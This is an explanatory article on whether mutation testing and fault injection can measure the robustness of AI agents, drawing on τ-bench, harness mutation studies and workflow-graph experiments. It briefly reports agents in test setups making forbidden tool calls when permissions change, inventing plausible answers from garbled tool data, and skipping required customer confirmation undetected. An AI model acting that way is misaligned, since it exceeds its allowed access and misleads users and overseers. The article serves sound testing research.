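# Can mutation testing and fault injection measure the robustness of AI agents?

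## What mutation testing, fault injection and agent evaluations do

Mutation testing and fault injection are decades-old software engineering methods that involve causing faults on purpose. In mutation testing, programmers plant small faults in a program and run its tests to see whether the tests detect them. In fault injection, engineers make part of a working system fail, or feed it bad data, and check whether the rest of the system can handle it. Since 2025, researchers have used both methods to try to measure the robustness of AI agents, which are language model systems that can refund orders, change bookings and edit records.

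### An agent at work, and how a benchmark grades it

A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when a developer gives it written instructions and tools, which are functions it can call to read or change something outside the conversation, and lets it pursue a task over several steps. In one task from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for customer-service agents, an online shop's customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The model first requests the order with a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a function and its arguments. Ordinary program code runs the function against the shop's database and adds the result to the text that the model receives next. The shop's written policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so the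 model has to tell Davis that she must choose, and that the return would save her 54.04 and the exchange 41.64. She picks the return and confirms it. The model then calls `return_delivered_order_items`, which changes the database, and reports back to her.

The *harness* is the program code that runs the tool calls and manages what the model sees. The *agent configuration* consists of the prompts, policy, tool definitions, permissions and any handoffs between agents that a developer writes to define an agent. It doesn't include the model's weights, which are the learned numbers inside the model. *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) uses a small example with three agents. A triage agent passes general questions to one specialist and seat changes to another, and a restriction blocks the first specialist from changing seats. A run's *trajectory* is its full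 record, including every message, tool call and tool result.

An *evaluation suite* is a set of such tasks together with *graders*, which determine whether a run was good. In τ-bench, a second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent never sees, such as that Davis is "in debt and sad today, but very brief". When the conversation ends, a program checks that the final database is identical to the one the correct actions would have produced, and that the agent's messages contain the required facts, in this case the strings "54.04" and "41.64". A run scores 1 if both checks succeed and 0 otherwise, whatever route the agent took.

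This check only works if each task has exactly one correct outcome, and Yao and colleagues spent most of their manual effort on ensuring that. They reworded the customers' instructions until the policy allowed only one outcome, ran each retail task more than 40 times, and inspected the tasks with low success rates for ambiguities. They concede that the check can still miss policy violations. An agent that issued the return without asking Davis to confirm would break the policy and still pass, because the database would look the same.

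An agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. The tools in τ-bench are deterministic, but two language models generate the conversation, which can differ between runs. This *run-to-run variation* is large enough that Yao and colleagues introduced a measure for it, pass^k, which is the chance that an agent succeeds in *all* of k attempts at a task. If a task has been run n times with c successes, the estimate is the number of ways to pick k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to pick k runs from all n. The benchmark then averages these estimates over tasks. With six successes in eight runs, pass^1 is 0.75 and pass^2 is 15/28, or about 0.54. The older measure pass@k is the chance of *at least one* success, and pass@2 for the same task would be 27/28. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, solved about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8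 was about 25%.

Later benchmarks have kept the design. According to *MUA-RL* (2025), τ²-bench adds 114 telecom tasks in which the customer can also use tools, as in a real technical-support call. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes the standard structure as having the same parts: a domain with tools and a database, a policy, a set of tasks and a simulated user.

### Mutation testing

Here is a three-line program that returns the smaller of two numbers.

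```
def smaller(a, b):
    if b < a: return b
    return a
```

Suppose its only test calls `smaller(2, 5)` and expects 2, and the program passes. To find out how well this test detects faults, a tool makes copies of the program, each with one small change. Each copy is a *mutant*, and the rule that produced it (such as "replace one comparison sign with another") is a *mutation operator*. The tool then runs the test on every mutant. The table shows the results for four mutants, both for this test and for a second test that is not yet in the suite.

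| Version | Change | `smaller(2, 5)` | `smaller(5, 2)` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 2 | 2 |
| Mutant A | `b < a` becomes `b > a` | 5 | 5 |
| Mutant B | last line returns `b` | 5 | 2 |
| Mutant C | second line returns `a` | 2 | 5 |
| Mutant D | `b < a` becomes `b <= a` | 2 | 2 |

The existing test gives a different answer on A and B than on the original, so it *kills* them. C and D *survive*. D differs from the original only in which number it returns when the two are equal. The result is the same either way, so no test can kill D. Testers call such a mutant *equivalent* and leave it out of the count. The *mutation score* is the number of killed mutants divided by the number that could be killed, here 2/3. Mutant C is the useful one because its survival shows that no test has the smaller number in second place. Adding `smaller(5, 2)` to the suite kills C and raises the score to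 1.

Nothing about the program improved in the process. It was correct from the start, and the score went up because the tests got better.

The founding paper of mutation testing is *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978), though *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing* (Jia and Harman, 2011) traces the idea to a student paper that Lipton wrote in 1971. Nobody can plant every possible fault, but the founders had two reasons to think that a few small ones would be enough. The first is the competent programmer hypothesis, which says that a programmer who understands the task writes a program that is either correct or close to a correct one. *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, 1980) almost defines the method this way, describing testing as the elimination of alternative programs close to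 the one being tested. The second is the coupling effect, the conjecture that tests that catch all the simple faults will also catch most of the complicated ones.

A mutant also has to be hard enough to catch. The textbook chapter *Fault-Based Testing* (2007) gives the example of a text-conversion program whose line buffer is the wrong size from the first line on. Every test would catch that mutant, so catching it is no evidence that the tests are good.

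### Fault injection

Fault injection comes from dependable computing, the branch of engineering that deals with systems people have to rely on. It depends on the distinction between faults, errors and failures, which are interchangeable in ordinary speech. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a *failure* as an event in which the service that users receive departs from correct service. An *error* is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a *fault* is the cause of the error.

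Suppose someone mistyped the price of Mei Davis's water bottle in the shop's database as 45.04. This fault lies dormant until the agent looks up the order and the wrong price enters the text it is working from, which is the error. If the agent then tells Davis that she will save 45.04, the service has failed. The return would still be the better choice, so the agent would pass τ-bench's database check but fail the check of its messages. An error doesn't always lead to a failure, though. The agent might fetch the price again from another source and correct itself, or Davis might only want to change her address, so the price wouldn't matter. Avižienis and colleagues stress that many errors never affect anything outside the system. Some systems have redundancy, intentional or not, that absorbs them, and in others the bad value is overwritten or never used.

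The chain also continues from one system into the next. When a lookup tool returns a wrong price, the tool has failed, and that failure is an external fault for the agent. Avižienis and colleagues define robustness as dependability with respect to external faults, which is close to what people mean when they ask whether an agent is robust to its tools breaking. Two forms of these faults matter a good deal for agents. An *explicit fault* shows the agent an error message, such as a timeout. A *silent fault* gives it a result that is well formed but wrong, like the wrong price.

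Studying faults by waiting for them to occur is slow. Crashes destroy evidence, and engineers often cannot recreate the conditions that led to one. *Fault Injection Techniques and Tools* (Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer, 1997) therefore recommends experiments in which engineers deliberately introduce faults through hardware or software and monitor the effects.

Netflix made the practice famous with Chaos Monkey, a program that randomly picks machines running the company's live service and shuts them down, only in working hours, when engineers are around to respond. Netflix released it publicly in July 2012, according to the references in *A Platform for Automating Chaos Experiments* (2017). According to *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017), Netflix wanted to push its engineers to design services that survive the loss of a machine, and everyone there now does this as a matter of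 course. The company later simulated the loss of an entire Amazon data-centre region, and the wider discipline became known as chaos engineering.

Basiri and colleagues outline a chaos experiment on the service that remembers where a viewer stopped watching. If that service fails, videos should start from the beginning. The engineers choose a small share of users and split them into two groups, then make every request to the bookmark service fail for one group only. They hypothesize that both groups will keep starting videos at about the same rate, and try to disprove it. They also monitor internal measures such as processor load and may stop the experiment early if these look bad, but they judge the result by what users experience, so a system with internal problems still passes if viewers notice nothing.

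*Assessing and Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Through Chaos Engineering* (Owotogbe, 2025) was among the first papers to propose chaos engineering for groups of cooperating agents, with simulated agent failures and communication delays instead of machine failures. It is a research plan and has no results on agents.

### Judging the tests, judging the system

Mutation testing and fault injection can use the same fault but have different criteria for a good result. A mutation tester wants the fault to cause a visible failure, because that shows the tests are sensitive, whereas an engineer who injects faults wants the system to keep working normally.

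An injected fault could make the order lookup in the Davis task return an error the first time the agent calls it. If the agent then tries again, gets the order, explains the choice and issues the return, τ-bench gives the run full marks, because the final database is right and the messages contain both sums. In fault injection, this result is a success for the agent, which recovered from a broken tool. Mutation testing would count the same result against the test suite, because the tests did not detect a planted fault.

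| After the fault | Mutation testing judges the tests | Fault injection judges the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The task ends correctly and the tests pass | Mutant survives, against the tests | Agent coped, in its favour |
| The task ends wrongly and a test fails | Mutant killed, in the tests' favour | Agent failed, against it |
| The task ends wrongly and the tests pass | Mutant survives, against the tests | Failure goes unrecorded, and the agent looks better than it is |

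The case in the bottom row is easy to produce. If a tester deletes the policy sentence that requires the customer's confirmation, an agent may start issuing returns without confirmation, which τ-bench's two checks cannot detect. The pass mark alone does not distinguish this run from the one in which the agent recovered.

What counts as detecting a fault is partly a choice. Kahani and Bagherzadeh include broken tools among their fourteen mutation operators. Under one of their criteria, a test kills a mutant if the observed tool calls, handoffs or blocked calls differ from the original's, even if the final reply is much the same. A suite that compares whole trajectories could therefore catch the extra lookup in the Davis run, which a suite that compares only end states would miss.

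A score may also describe only one part of the system. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, studied what happens when an agent updates a support ticket and the confirmation gets lost. If the harness retries, it may apply the update twice, and if it assumes success, it may hide the fact that the update never happened. Xu recorded 96 model responses in advance and replayed them to different versions of the harness while injecting crashes and other faults, so no model ran during the trials. In 200 trials with crashes or repeated requests, the most heavily safeguarded harness never carried out an action twice, while each of three simpler ones did so 117 times. These results don't show how a model would have reacted to the missing confirmation, and Xu doesn't claim that they do.

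Kahani and Bagherzadeh change the agent configuration instead, for example by deleting a handoff or lifting a restriction, then run the agents with a live model and score the tests. They state that they are not trying to measure the model's robustness. To learn about the agent's own behaviour, an experimenter has to keep the model running, alter what its tools return, and observe what it does next. The grader can also be measured separately, for instance by giving it trajectories with a known fault, such as the unconfirmed return, and counting how many it marks as good.

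### What the classical methods take for granted

Both methods grew up around conventional software, and they rest on assumptions that mostly went without saying there.

One assumption is that behaviour is repeatable. A mutant counts as killed when its result differs from the original's, which is informative only if the original would give the same result when run twice. `smaller(2, 5)`, for example, returns 2 every time. Conventional software is not always this repeatable. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault elusive when engineers cannot reliably trigger it, and they put most of the faults that remain in large, complex programs in that class. Chaos engineering needs less repeatability because it compares groups of users rather than single runs, but the normal state must still be steady enough to predict, which Basiri and colleagues name as one of its fundamental assumptions. For agents,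 Kahani and Bagherzadeh run each test three times on the original and three times on the mutant and use the majority result. The comparison case throughout is the *clean run*, one with no fault planted or injected.

A test also needs somebody or something that knows the right answer, and testers call the difficulty of supplying it the oracle problem. For `smaller` the right answer is obvious. *Fault-Based Testing* describes a less obvious case, discovered by accident. One of its authors had been using the chapter's example program regularly and believed it was correct. Then a mutant survived a new test that should have killed it, because the original program contained a bug and both versions failed in the same way. Checking the output against an independently known answer, rather than comparing the two versions, would have revealed the bug.

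The last assumption is that the artificial faults resemble real ones. Mutation testing relies on the competent programmer hypothesis and the coupling effect to justify using small changes in place of the mistakes programmers really make. In fault injection, surviving a simulated outage is reassuring only if real outages are similar. Basiri and colleagues advise choosing events that could happen in the real world, starting with the records of past outages.

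## The case that mutation scores can grade an agent's tests

An agent's harness is ordinary program code, so the assumptions behind mutation testing mostly hold for it. Developers usually test this code with a scripted stand-in for the model that returns the same reply every time. If a test passes on the original harness and fails on a mutant, the mutation is almost certainly the reason. There is little reason to trust mutation scores less here than for conventional software. A more ambitious claim is that mutation scores can also grade tests of the agent configuration, which require a live model.

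### Mutants in the harness

Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, ran two standard mutation tools, mutmut for Python and StrykerJS for TypeScript, on ten open-source agents with at least 10,000 GitHub stars each. The agents include the general-purpose OpenClaw, the browser-operating Browser Use and several that write or review code. Xiong and colleagues mutated only *LLM-dependent harness code*, meaning harness statements that depend, directly or through other statements, on a language model's output. Here is a shortened version of their example.

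```
client = OpenAI(timeout=30)
message = invoke(messages)
for call in message.tool_calls or []:
    tool = TOOL_REGISTRY[call.name]
    args = json.loads(call.arguments)
    results.append(tool(**args))
```

The first line sets up a connection and runs the same way whatever the model replies, so it falls outside the definition. The model's output enters on the second line, and everything below depends on it. Xiong and colleagues wrote an analysis tool to find such code in large programs. It starts at every call to a model and follows the returned values through assignments, fields and function calls until it finds nothing new. On average it marked 22% of an agent's lines but 32% of its branches, the points where a program chooses between paths, so code that handles model output contains a disproportionate share of an agent's branches.

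The `or []` in the third line handles replies that contain no tool calls. If a mutant removes it, the program crashes whenever the model answers the user without calling a tool. A test whose scripted model always calls a tool will run the mutated line and still pass, so the mutant survives. A developer who looks at the survivor can see that the tests lack a scripted reply with no tool calls.

On average across the ten agents, the developers' own tests ran 44% of the lines of LLM-dependent code and killed 33.6% of the mutants. Mutation scores ranged from 3.6% for RD-Agent, which automates data-driven research, to 70.9% for the coding agent Kimi Code. About 38% of the mutants were in code that no test ran. Another 26% or so ran in at least one test but made no test fail.

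A coverage report only records which lines ran, so it would miss that second group. Comparing agents by coverage also gives different results from comparing them by mutation score. Aider's tests run 54% of this code's lines and OpenClaw's run 57%, but Aider's kill 35% of the mutants and OpenClaw's kill 53%. SWE-agent's tests run far more of the code than Browser Use's (45% against 28%) but kill slightly fewer mutants.

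These scores are somewhat too low because Xiong and colleagues divide by all the mutants they generated, including equivalent ones. OpenClaw alone had almost 47,000 mutants, too many to check by hand. Equivalent mutants are unlikely to explain a score of 3.6%, but they make small differences between agents hard to interpret.

Xiong and colleagues also looked into why Kimi Code did so well. All ten projects use fake models in their tests. Kimi Code's developers had built reusable helpers that produce valid model replies for different situations, replay realistic sequences of events and imitate the servers the agent connects to. OpenClaw's fakes were more ad hoc, which makes it laborious to set up the state that deeper code needs. In a hand-labelled sample of 700 branch conditions from all ten agents, those that handle error recovery were among the least tested. Tests exercised every outcome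 for only 18% of them (9 of 51), compared with 38% of the conditions that handle tool calls.

### Does a higher score mean more real bugs found?

A mutation score is only useful as a grade if tests that kill more mutants also catch more real bugs. Xiong and colleagues provide some evidence on this with HarnessTester, which uses a language model to write new tests. The model is instructed to follow the data formats and call sequences that harness components require of each other, and it can look up the relevant definitions in the code. On all ten agents, HarnessTester raised the mutation score more than any rival test generator did. On SWE-agent, for instance, it added 43 percentage points, while the best rival added 22.

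They then collected 250 harness bugs that developers had fixed but that the tests at the time had missed. Each generator received the location of the faulty code but no description of the bug or its fix. A bug counted as found if a generated test failed on the old version and passed on the repaired one, and a reviewer agreed that the test had exposed the same bug. HarnessTester found 43 bugs, a version of it without support for formats and call sequences found 15, and the best competing generator found 2.

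The generator with the best mutation scores was also the best at finding real bugs, but the relationship was looser below first place. On OpenClaw, HarnessTester's tests killed 185 additional mutants and found 10 of 88 historical bugs. Qodo Cover, the rival generator, killed 147 and found 2, while a reduced version of HarnessTester killed 141 and found 4. The full HarnessTester thus killed about a quarter more mutants than Qodo Cover but found five times as many bugs, and the reduced version found twice as many bugs as Qodo Cover despite killing slightly fewer mutants. The two experiments gave the generators different targets, so the numbers shouldn't be expected to match exactly, but these results don't support using a mutation score to predict how many bugs a test suite will catch.

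The experiment also can't show whether Kimi Code's test suite, at 70.9%, protects its users better than RD-Agent's, at 3.6%. By design, the benchmark contains only bugs that the developers' own tests missed, so all ten original suites would score zero on it. Even when pointed at the right function, the best generator caught only 43 of the 250 bugs (17%).

The search for untested code did produce useful tests. HarnessTester found 122 bugs in the latest versions of the agents. Of these, 88 were previously unknown, and developers had confirmed 69 of those 88 when the paper was submitted. One bug was in Browser Use, which masks passwords and similar secrets before saving a record of what the agent did. The masking code handled text and dictionaries but left a list inside another list unchanged, so a secret there was saved in plain text. This is an ordinary coding mistake in code that few tests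 reached, and it can expose secrets even when the model works correctly.

### Mutants chosen by an outsider

A smaller study, *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites* (Xu and Tao, 2026), makes a cleaner case for the method. It examined automatic checks on the part of an agent's chat interface that rebuilds the visible conversation from incoming events. The interface has to end up with the right messages even if events arrive late, twice, out of order or addressed to another session. The tests do not run a model.

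Developers often validate such checks by showing that they pass a correct program and fail a badly broken one. Xu and Tao's eleven checks all passed the correct version, and eight failed on a version with every kind of defect built in. Xu and Tao then took the correct version and removed only the safeguard that recognises a repeated event by its identifier. All eleven checks still passed, including two that were supposed to test repetition. Those two were actually testing order, because their repeated events carried sequence numbers and another safeguard rejects any event whose number isn't newer than the last one.

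Xu and Tao added a twelfth check to close this gap, then froze the suite and recorded its hash, a digital fingerprint that would reveal any later change. They then obtained ten new mutants from a critical reader who knew what the system did and what the checks were called, but had not seen the test inputs. The frozen suite killed five of these ten mutants.

Xu and Tao compared the five surviving mutants with the original program at every step of every test. Three never behaved differently, because no test supplied an input for which the change mattered. The other two corrupted the program's internal state, but the errors never reached anything the tests checked. Xu and Tao wrote down which kind of missing input should account for each survivor, then added five inputs without changing the logic of the existing checks. The tests then caught all five mutants, each with the check they had predicted.

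They don't present the resulting ten out of ten as a new score, because they wrote the inputs while looking at the surviving mutants. They also warn that five out of ten describes a deliberately difficult set of mutants and doesn't estimate how many naturally occurring faults the checks would catch. The study is tiny, with ten mutants and one program, but the suite could have failed, and it did. The surviving mutants then revealed specific missing inputs that a coverage figure or an unbroken record of passing tests would not have.

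### From program code to prompts and permissions

Developers also write and edit an agent's configuration, and they can break it in the same ways. A developer might drop an instruction while shortening a prompt, or give an agent a tool meant for a different agent. A tester can deliberately introduce regressions like these too.

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, March 2026) set out an early version of this idea with twelve operators. Four change the prompt by substituting a synonym, reordering instructions, adding irrelevant text or deleting an instruction. Three remove, reorder or misdescribe tools, two replace the model with another or an older one, and three cut, pollute or shuffle the agent's context. Because an agent's behavior varies between runs, Bhardwaj defines a kill statistically. A mutant counts as killed if the suite's overall verdict changes, if the mutant's pass rate differs from the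 original's by a statistically significant amount above a set minimum, or if the distribution of outputs or trajectory features shifts significantly. A mutant is equivalent if its outputs have the same distribution as the original's for every possible input.

Bhardwaj also offers a theorem about what the score is worth. Let τ be the suite's mutation score and δ the size of a real regression in the agent's behaviour. The chance that the suite detects the regression is then at least

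τ × (1 − e^(−δ/δ₀)),

where δ₀ depends on how much a single mutation changes behaviour on average. With a score of 0.8 and a regression of size δ₀, this guarantees a detection chance of about 0.51. The proof assumes the coupling effect, though, in the form that any complex regression breaks down into simple faults like the planted ones. For conventional programs that was the founders' conjecture. The theorem takes it over as a premise for agents and so can't be evidence that it holds for them.

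Another awkward consequence of Bhardwaj's definition of equivalence is that one suite could get different scores on two agents with identical prompts and tools but different models. A mutant that replaces a word in the prompt with a synonym is equivalent, and so isn't counted, if the agent behaves the same, but the suite has to catch it if the agent's behavior changes. In conventional mutation testing, equivalence depends only on the program.

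### The workflow as a graph

Kahani and Bagherzadeh ran the largest experiment on configurations, testing ten workflows built with the OpenAI Agents SDK, a software kit for multi-agent systems. They represented each workflow as a graph whose nodes are agents and tools. The edges show which tools each agent may use, which tools it must not use, and which other agents it can hand the conversation to.

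One of the ten is the customer-service example, in which a triage agent can hand a conversation to an FAQ agent or a seat-booking agent. Each can hand it back, which makes four handoffs. The FAQ agent may call `faq_lookup_tool` and the seat-booking agent may call `update_seat`. The other four combinations of agent and tool are restricted.

The tests also come from the graph, by a method that Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) described in May in *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*. The method starts with a list of *obligations*, each stating how a test should exercise one element of the graph: reach this agent, use this allowed tool, take this handoff, or try to get past this restriction. The customer-service workflow has 3 + 2 + 4 + 4 = 13 obligations, and the ten workflows together have 403. A language model then writes a user message for each obligation, such as a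 request to change a seat. The tools are stand-ins that record calls, so the tests measure which agent tried to do what, but not whether a real booking system would have worked.

Kahani and Bagherzadeh sorted their fourteen mutation operators into four families. The table gives the number of mutants they ran, the number they considered killable, and the share of killable mutants that two of their test suites killed. All its figures use their K-Outcome criterion, explained below.

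| Family | Change | Mutants run | Killable | Smoke tests | Task-style tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handoffs | Remove a handoff | 40 | 39 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| | Redirect it to another agent | 96 | 95 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| | Reverse it | 36 | 35 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| | Add a spurious one | 120 | 112 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Tools | Remove an allowed tool | 63 | 62 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| | Replace it with another tool | 157 | 154 | 0.96 | 0.65 |
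| | Make a tool return errors or garbled data | 80 | 62 | 0.73 | 0.26 |
| | Rename a tool | 45 | 45 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Permissions | Turn a restriction into a permission | 126 | 125 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| | Turn a permission into a restriction | 63 | 63 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| | Delete a restriction without granting permission | 126 | 100 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Agents | Remove an agent | 38 | 38 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | Swap two agents' instructions | 47 | 43 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
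| | Delete an agent's instructions | 47 | 37 | 0.38 | 0.32 |

*K-Struct*, the kill criterion described earlier, registers any change in which tool calls, blocked calls and handoffs occur. *K-Outcome* compares the order of the tool calls and handoffs, and whether the final reply completes the task or reports that the agent can't do it. *K-Safety* records a kill when an agent in the mutant successfully calls a tool that the original workflow forbids it to use, so it doesn't require comparing trajectories.

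One mutant removes the handoff from the triage agent to the FAQ agent. When a customer asks a general question, the original workflow records that handoff and then a call to `faq_lookup_tool`. In the mutant, the triage agent replies that no FAQ agent is available, and neither event occurs. K-Struct and K-Outcome both count this as a kill, but K-Safety doesn't because no agent made a forbidden call. A suite that contains only seat-change requests doesn't use the missing handoff, so the mutant is likely to pass it.

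An ordinary question about baggage may not expose the mutant that permits the FAQ agent to call `update_seat`, because it gives the agent no reason to change a seat. The suite has to include a message that could lead the agent to change a seat itself. The agent responds to that message by reporting that the tool is forbidden in the original workflow, but in the mutant it sometimes makes the call. When it does, K-Safety registers a kill even if the reply to the customer looks normal.

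Under the majority vote, a test kills a mutant if at least two of its three runs on that mutant differ from the original's majority result or, for K-Safety, contain a forbidden call. To limit the number of runs, Kahani and Bagherzadeh ran each mutant only on tests connected to the changed part of the graph and capped the mutants per operator. The final experiment had 1,084 mutants and 29,601 agent runs, all with GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025.

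### What the smaller suites missed

Kahani and Bagherzadeh compared the full set of tests with three smaller suites drawn from it. The "smoke tests" imitate a developer's quick checks and concentrate on agents within two handoffs of the start. The "task-style" suite has one test that reaches each agent, plus one test of tool use for each agent that has tools. The third suite is a random tenth of all obligations.

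| Suite | K-Struct | K-Outcome | K-Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke tests | 0.717 | 0.725 | 0.559 |
| Task-style tests | 0.560 | 0.563 | 0.503 |
| Random tenth | 0.488 | 0.506 | 0.401 |
| Full set | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Under K-Struct, the best of the smaller suites missed more than a quarter of the mutants. The three suites each missed between 44% and 60% of the mutants that led to a forbidden tool call.

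The explanation for the poor result on forbidden calls is persuasive even without the exact numbers. Tests of ordinary tasks check whether agents do what they are supposed to do. Removing a handoff or a tool breaks such a task, so the test fails. If an agent is given too much access, the task still succeeds, and only a test that tries to misuse the access can detect the change. A mutation score can reveal this gap even when every suite in the comparison has a perfect pass rate on the original workflow. This is the strongest argument for applying the method to configurations, and developers can act on it by writing a test for each forbidden action that would matter.

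How far to trust the numbers themselves is another question.

### The perfect score and the denominator

The full set of tests scored 1.000 because of how Kahani and Bagherzadeh defined the denominator. They count a mutant as killable if at least one test connected to the changed element kills it. The full set contains all of those tests, so it kills every killable mutant by definition. They acknowledge this and describe the full set as a reference point.

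Under K-Struct, 983 of the 1,084 mutants were killable, and the scores excluded the other 101. Measured against all 1,084, the full set killed 91% and the smoke tests about 65%. Those figures are too low, since some of the 101 are presumably equivalent, but nobody checked which. The true scores lie somewhere between these figures and the ones based only on killable mutants.

Mutants with broken tools were excluded from the score especially often. Of 80, only 45 were killable under K-Struct and 62 under K-Outcome. The agent may have coped with the fault in some of the rest, but in others it may have invented an answer. When Kahani and Bagherzadeh made the customer-service tools return garbled data in their earlier coverage study, the agent sometimes turned it into a plausible-looking answer. In such a run the agent calls the usual tool and appears to complete the task, so the run would not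 count as a kill under any of the mutation study's criteria. If no test killed the mutant, it would be left out of the denominator as though the fault were harmless, and the full test set would keep its perfect score despite missing the invented answers.

Xu and Tao avoided this problem by fixing the list of mutants before running the suite. Any mutant that survived then counted against the tests until an examination showed why it had survived.

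### The suites in the comparison

Kahani and Bagherzadeh built all the smaller suites themselves as deliberately simple stand-ins for common practice, and they state that the task-style suite is not an independent benchmark. The mutation scores of 0.40 to 0.56 therefore describe three selection rules, and developers' actual suites could do better or worse. A real suite might include the obvious misuse cases, but it might also check only whether the final database is correct, which would catch less than the comparison of whole trajectories used for all the suites here. There is much less evidence about independently written suites, though Yadav (2026), in *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions*, planted seven defects in an airline agent and found that the hand-written tasks of τ²-bench detected none of them.

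None of the comparisons holds the number of tests constant. On the customer-service workflow, the full set has 13 tests, the task-style suite 5 and the random suite about 1. It is therefore unclear how much of the gap comes from choosing tests by the graph and how much from running more of them. The smaller suites are also selections from the full set, so none of them could have beaten it. The random suite, a tenth of the full set, still killed almost half of the mutants under K-Struct, so many of the planted faults must have been easy to detect, or at least easy to count as detected.

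### A deleted restriction that changes very little

The operator that deletes a restriction without granting permission has the lowest scores in the table. The smaller suites caught only 19% to 28% of its mutants. Kahani and Bagherzadeh explain that removing a restriction silently adds a capability that the agent seldom uses. This contradicts their definition of the operator, under which the tool remains uncallable because no permission replaces the restriction.

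Their data support the definition. None of the 126 mutants with a deleted restriction led to a forbidden call, while 116 of the 126 that turned a restriction into a permission did. The mutants that the smaller suites missed in the first group therefore can't have given the agent new access.

Some of what they missed may only be a change in the records. If an agent tries a forbidden call, the original workflow logs a blocked attempt. Without the restriction, that entry could disappear even though the call still fails. But the agent has to attempt the call first, which was rare in the coverage study. For that study, Kahani and Bagherzadeh wrote messages designed to provoke forbidden calls, with up to five attempts for each restriction, and succeeded for 23 of 248. On the customer-service workflow they succeeded for none of the four, mostly because requests to change a seat went to the agent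 that was allowed to change it. Yet in the mutation study, 91 of the 126 deleted restrictions (72%) counted as killed under K-Struct. That is a lot of detections for a change with almost no practical effect, and ordinary differences between runs could account for some of them.

The operator that actually grants excessive permissions gives better evidence about them. Under K-Outcome, the smaller suites caught 49% to 62% of its mutants, which is still poor but two or three times the rate for deleted restrictions.

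In all ten workflows, the number of restrictions equals the number of agent-tool pairs that aren't allowed. The largest workflow has 12 agents and 12 tools, so 12 of its 144 pairs are allowed and 132 are restricted. This suggests that the extraction step treated every tool an agent had not received as one it was forbidden to use. The test environment then offered all tools to all agents and blocked the restricted calls. A mutant that grants a permission therefore resembles a developer giving an agent one tool too many. That mistake is realistic, but it differs from deleting a prohibition that somebody had written for a reason.

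### The missing control

A control for this experiment would be to test an unchanged copy of each workflow as if it were a mutant. Any kills of that copy would be false, and their number would show how much to subtract from the mutants' kills. Kahani and Bagherzadeh ran the original workflows only as the reference for judging the mutants, and they report no comparison of the original with itself. They write that they report the rate of unstable kills, but their results don't include it. Their majority vote over three runs reduces false kills but doesn't rule them out.

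Their earlier results give a reason to want that number. With the same model and up to five attempts per message, the tests in the coverage study produced only 31 of the 41 handoffs and 45 of the 65 permitted tool uses. In the mutation study, deleting a handoff changed the observed behaviour in 39 of 40 cases, and deleting a permitted tool changed it in 62 of 63. If an agent wasn't using a handoff, removing it should usually make no difference. The higher rates in the mutation study could come from better messages, from running each mutant on several connected tests, or partly from chance differences between runs. Only a control would distinguish these explanations.

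The ranking of the suites is more reliable than their scores. In a smaller pilot run, as in the main experiment, the full set scored highest and the random suite lowest. But a subset of tests can't outscore the full set, and the random suite was the smallest on most workflows, so this ranking would be likely even with a fair number of false kills.

### Whose quality the score measures

A mutation score for harness code depends on the program, the mutants and the tests, but when the tests run a live model, the score also depends on that model. Kahani and Bagherzadeh note that the smaller suites caught some forbidden calls only because the model occasionally made one without being pushed. They say these suites would score zero under K-Safety with an ideal model that never takes a forbidden action unless pushed. A developer who switched to a better-behaved model could therefore see the score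 fall without any change to the tests.

They aimed to score the tests, not the model, but this dependence limits how a developer can use the score. Two suites are comparable if they are run against the same mutants with the same model, as they were in this experiment. If one company's suite scored 0.56 and another's scored 0.72, on different agents with different models, the scores wouldn't show which company had the better tests. A customer also couldn't learn from either score how that agent behaves when one of its tools breaks.

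## The case that injected faults can measure the agent itself

An experimenter can find out how an agent behaves when a tool breaks by deliberately breaking one. Researchers who do this treat robustness as the share of its normal performance that an agent keeps when its environment is faulty. An agent that completes 80 of 100 tasks with working tools and 60 of the same 100 with faulty ones has kept three quarters of its performance. This result measures the agent rather than its tests, though the experimenter still needs a reliable grader.

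Most benchmarks can't provide this number because their tools always work. Several research groups published fault-injection results in 2026, the year after Owotogbe's research plan.

### Between the agent and its tools

An injector is ordinary code that sits between the agent and its tools. When the model makes a call to look up Mei Davis's order, the harness passes the call to the injector, which checks it against a rule such as "the first call to the order lookup". If the call matches, the injector returns an error message or an altered result, which reaches the model in the same way as a real result. Otherwise, it forwards the call to the shop's database and returns the real result. *AgentCheck* (2026), a workbench for testing agents, uses this arrangement. The injector leaves the model, the prompt and the tools unchanged, so an experimenter can give many agents exactly the same fault.

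The experimenter chooses the type of fault, when it occurs, how long it lasts and whether the agent can see it. If only the first lookup of Davis's order times out, the agent can try again. If every lookup times out, it has to find the order some other way or tell Davis that it can't help. If the fault is silent, the agent will try to recover only if it notices that something is wrong.

### Repeated runs, reworded requests and failing tools

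*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) combines tool faults with chance differences between runs and changes in how users phrase a request. Its combined measure, the *reliability surface* R(k, ε, λ), is τ-bench's pass^k (success in all of k attempts), averaged over tasks, when requests are reworded at level ε and tools fail at level λ.

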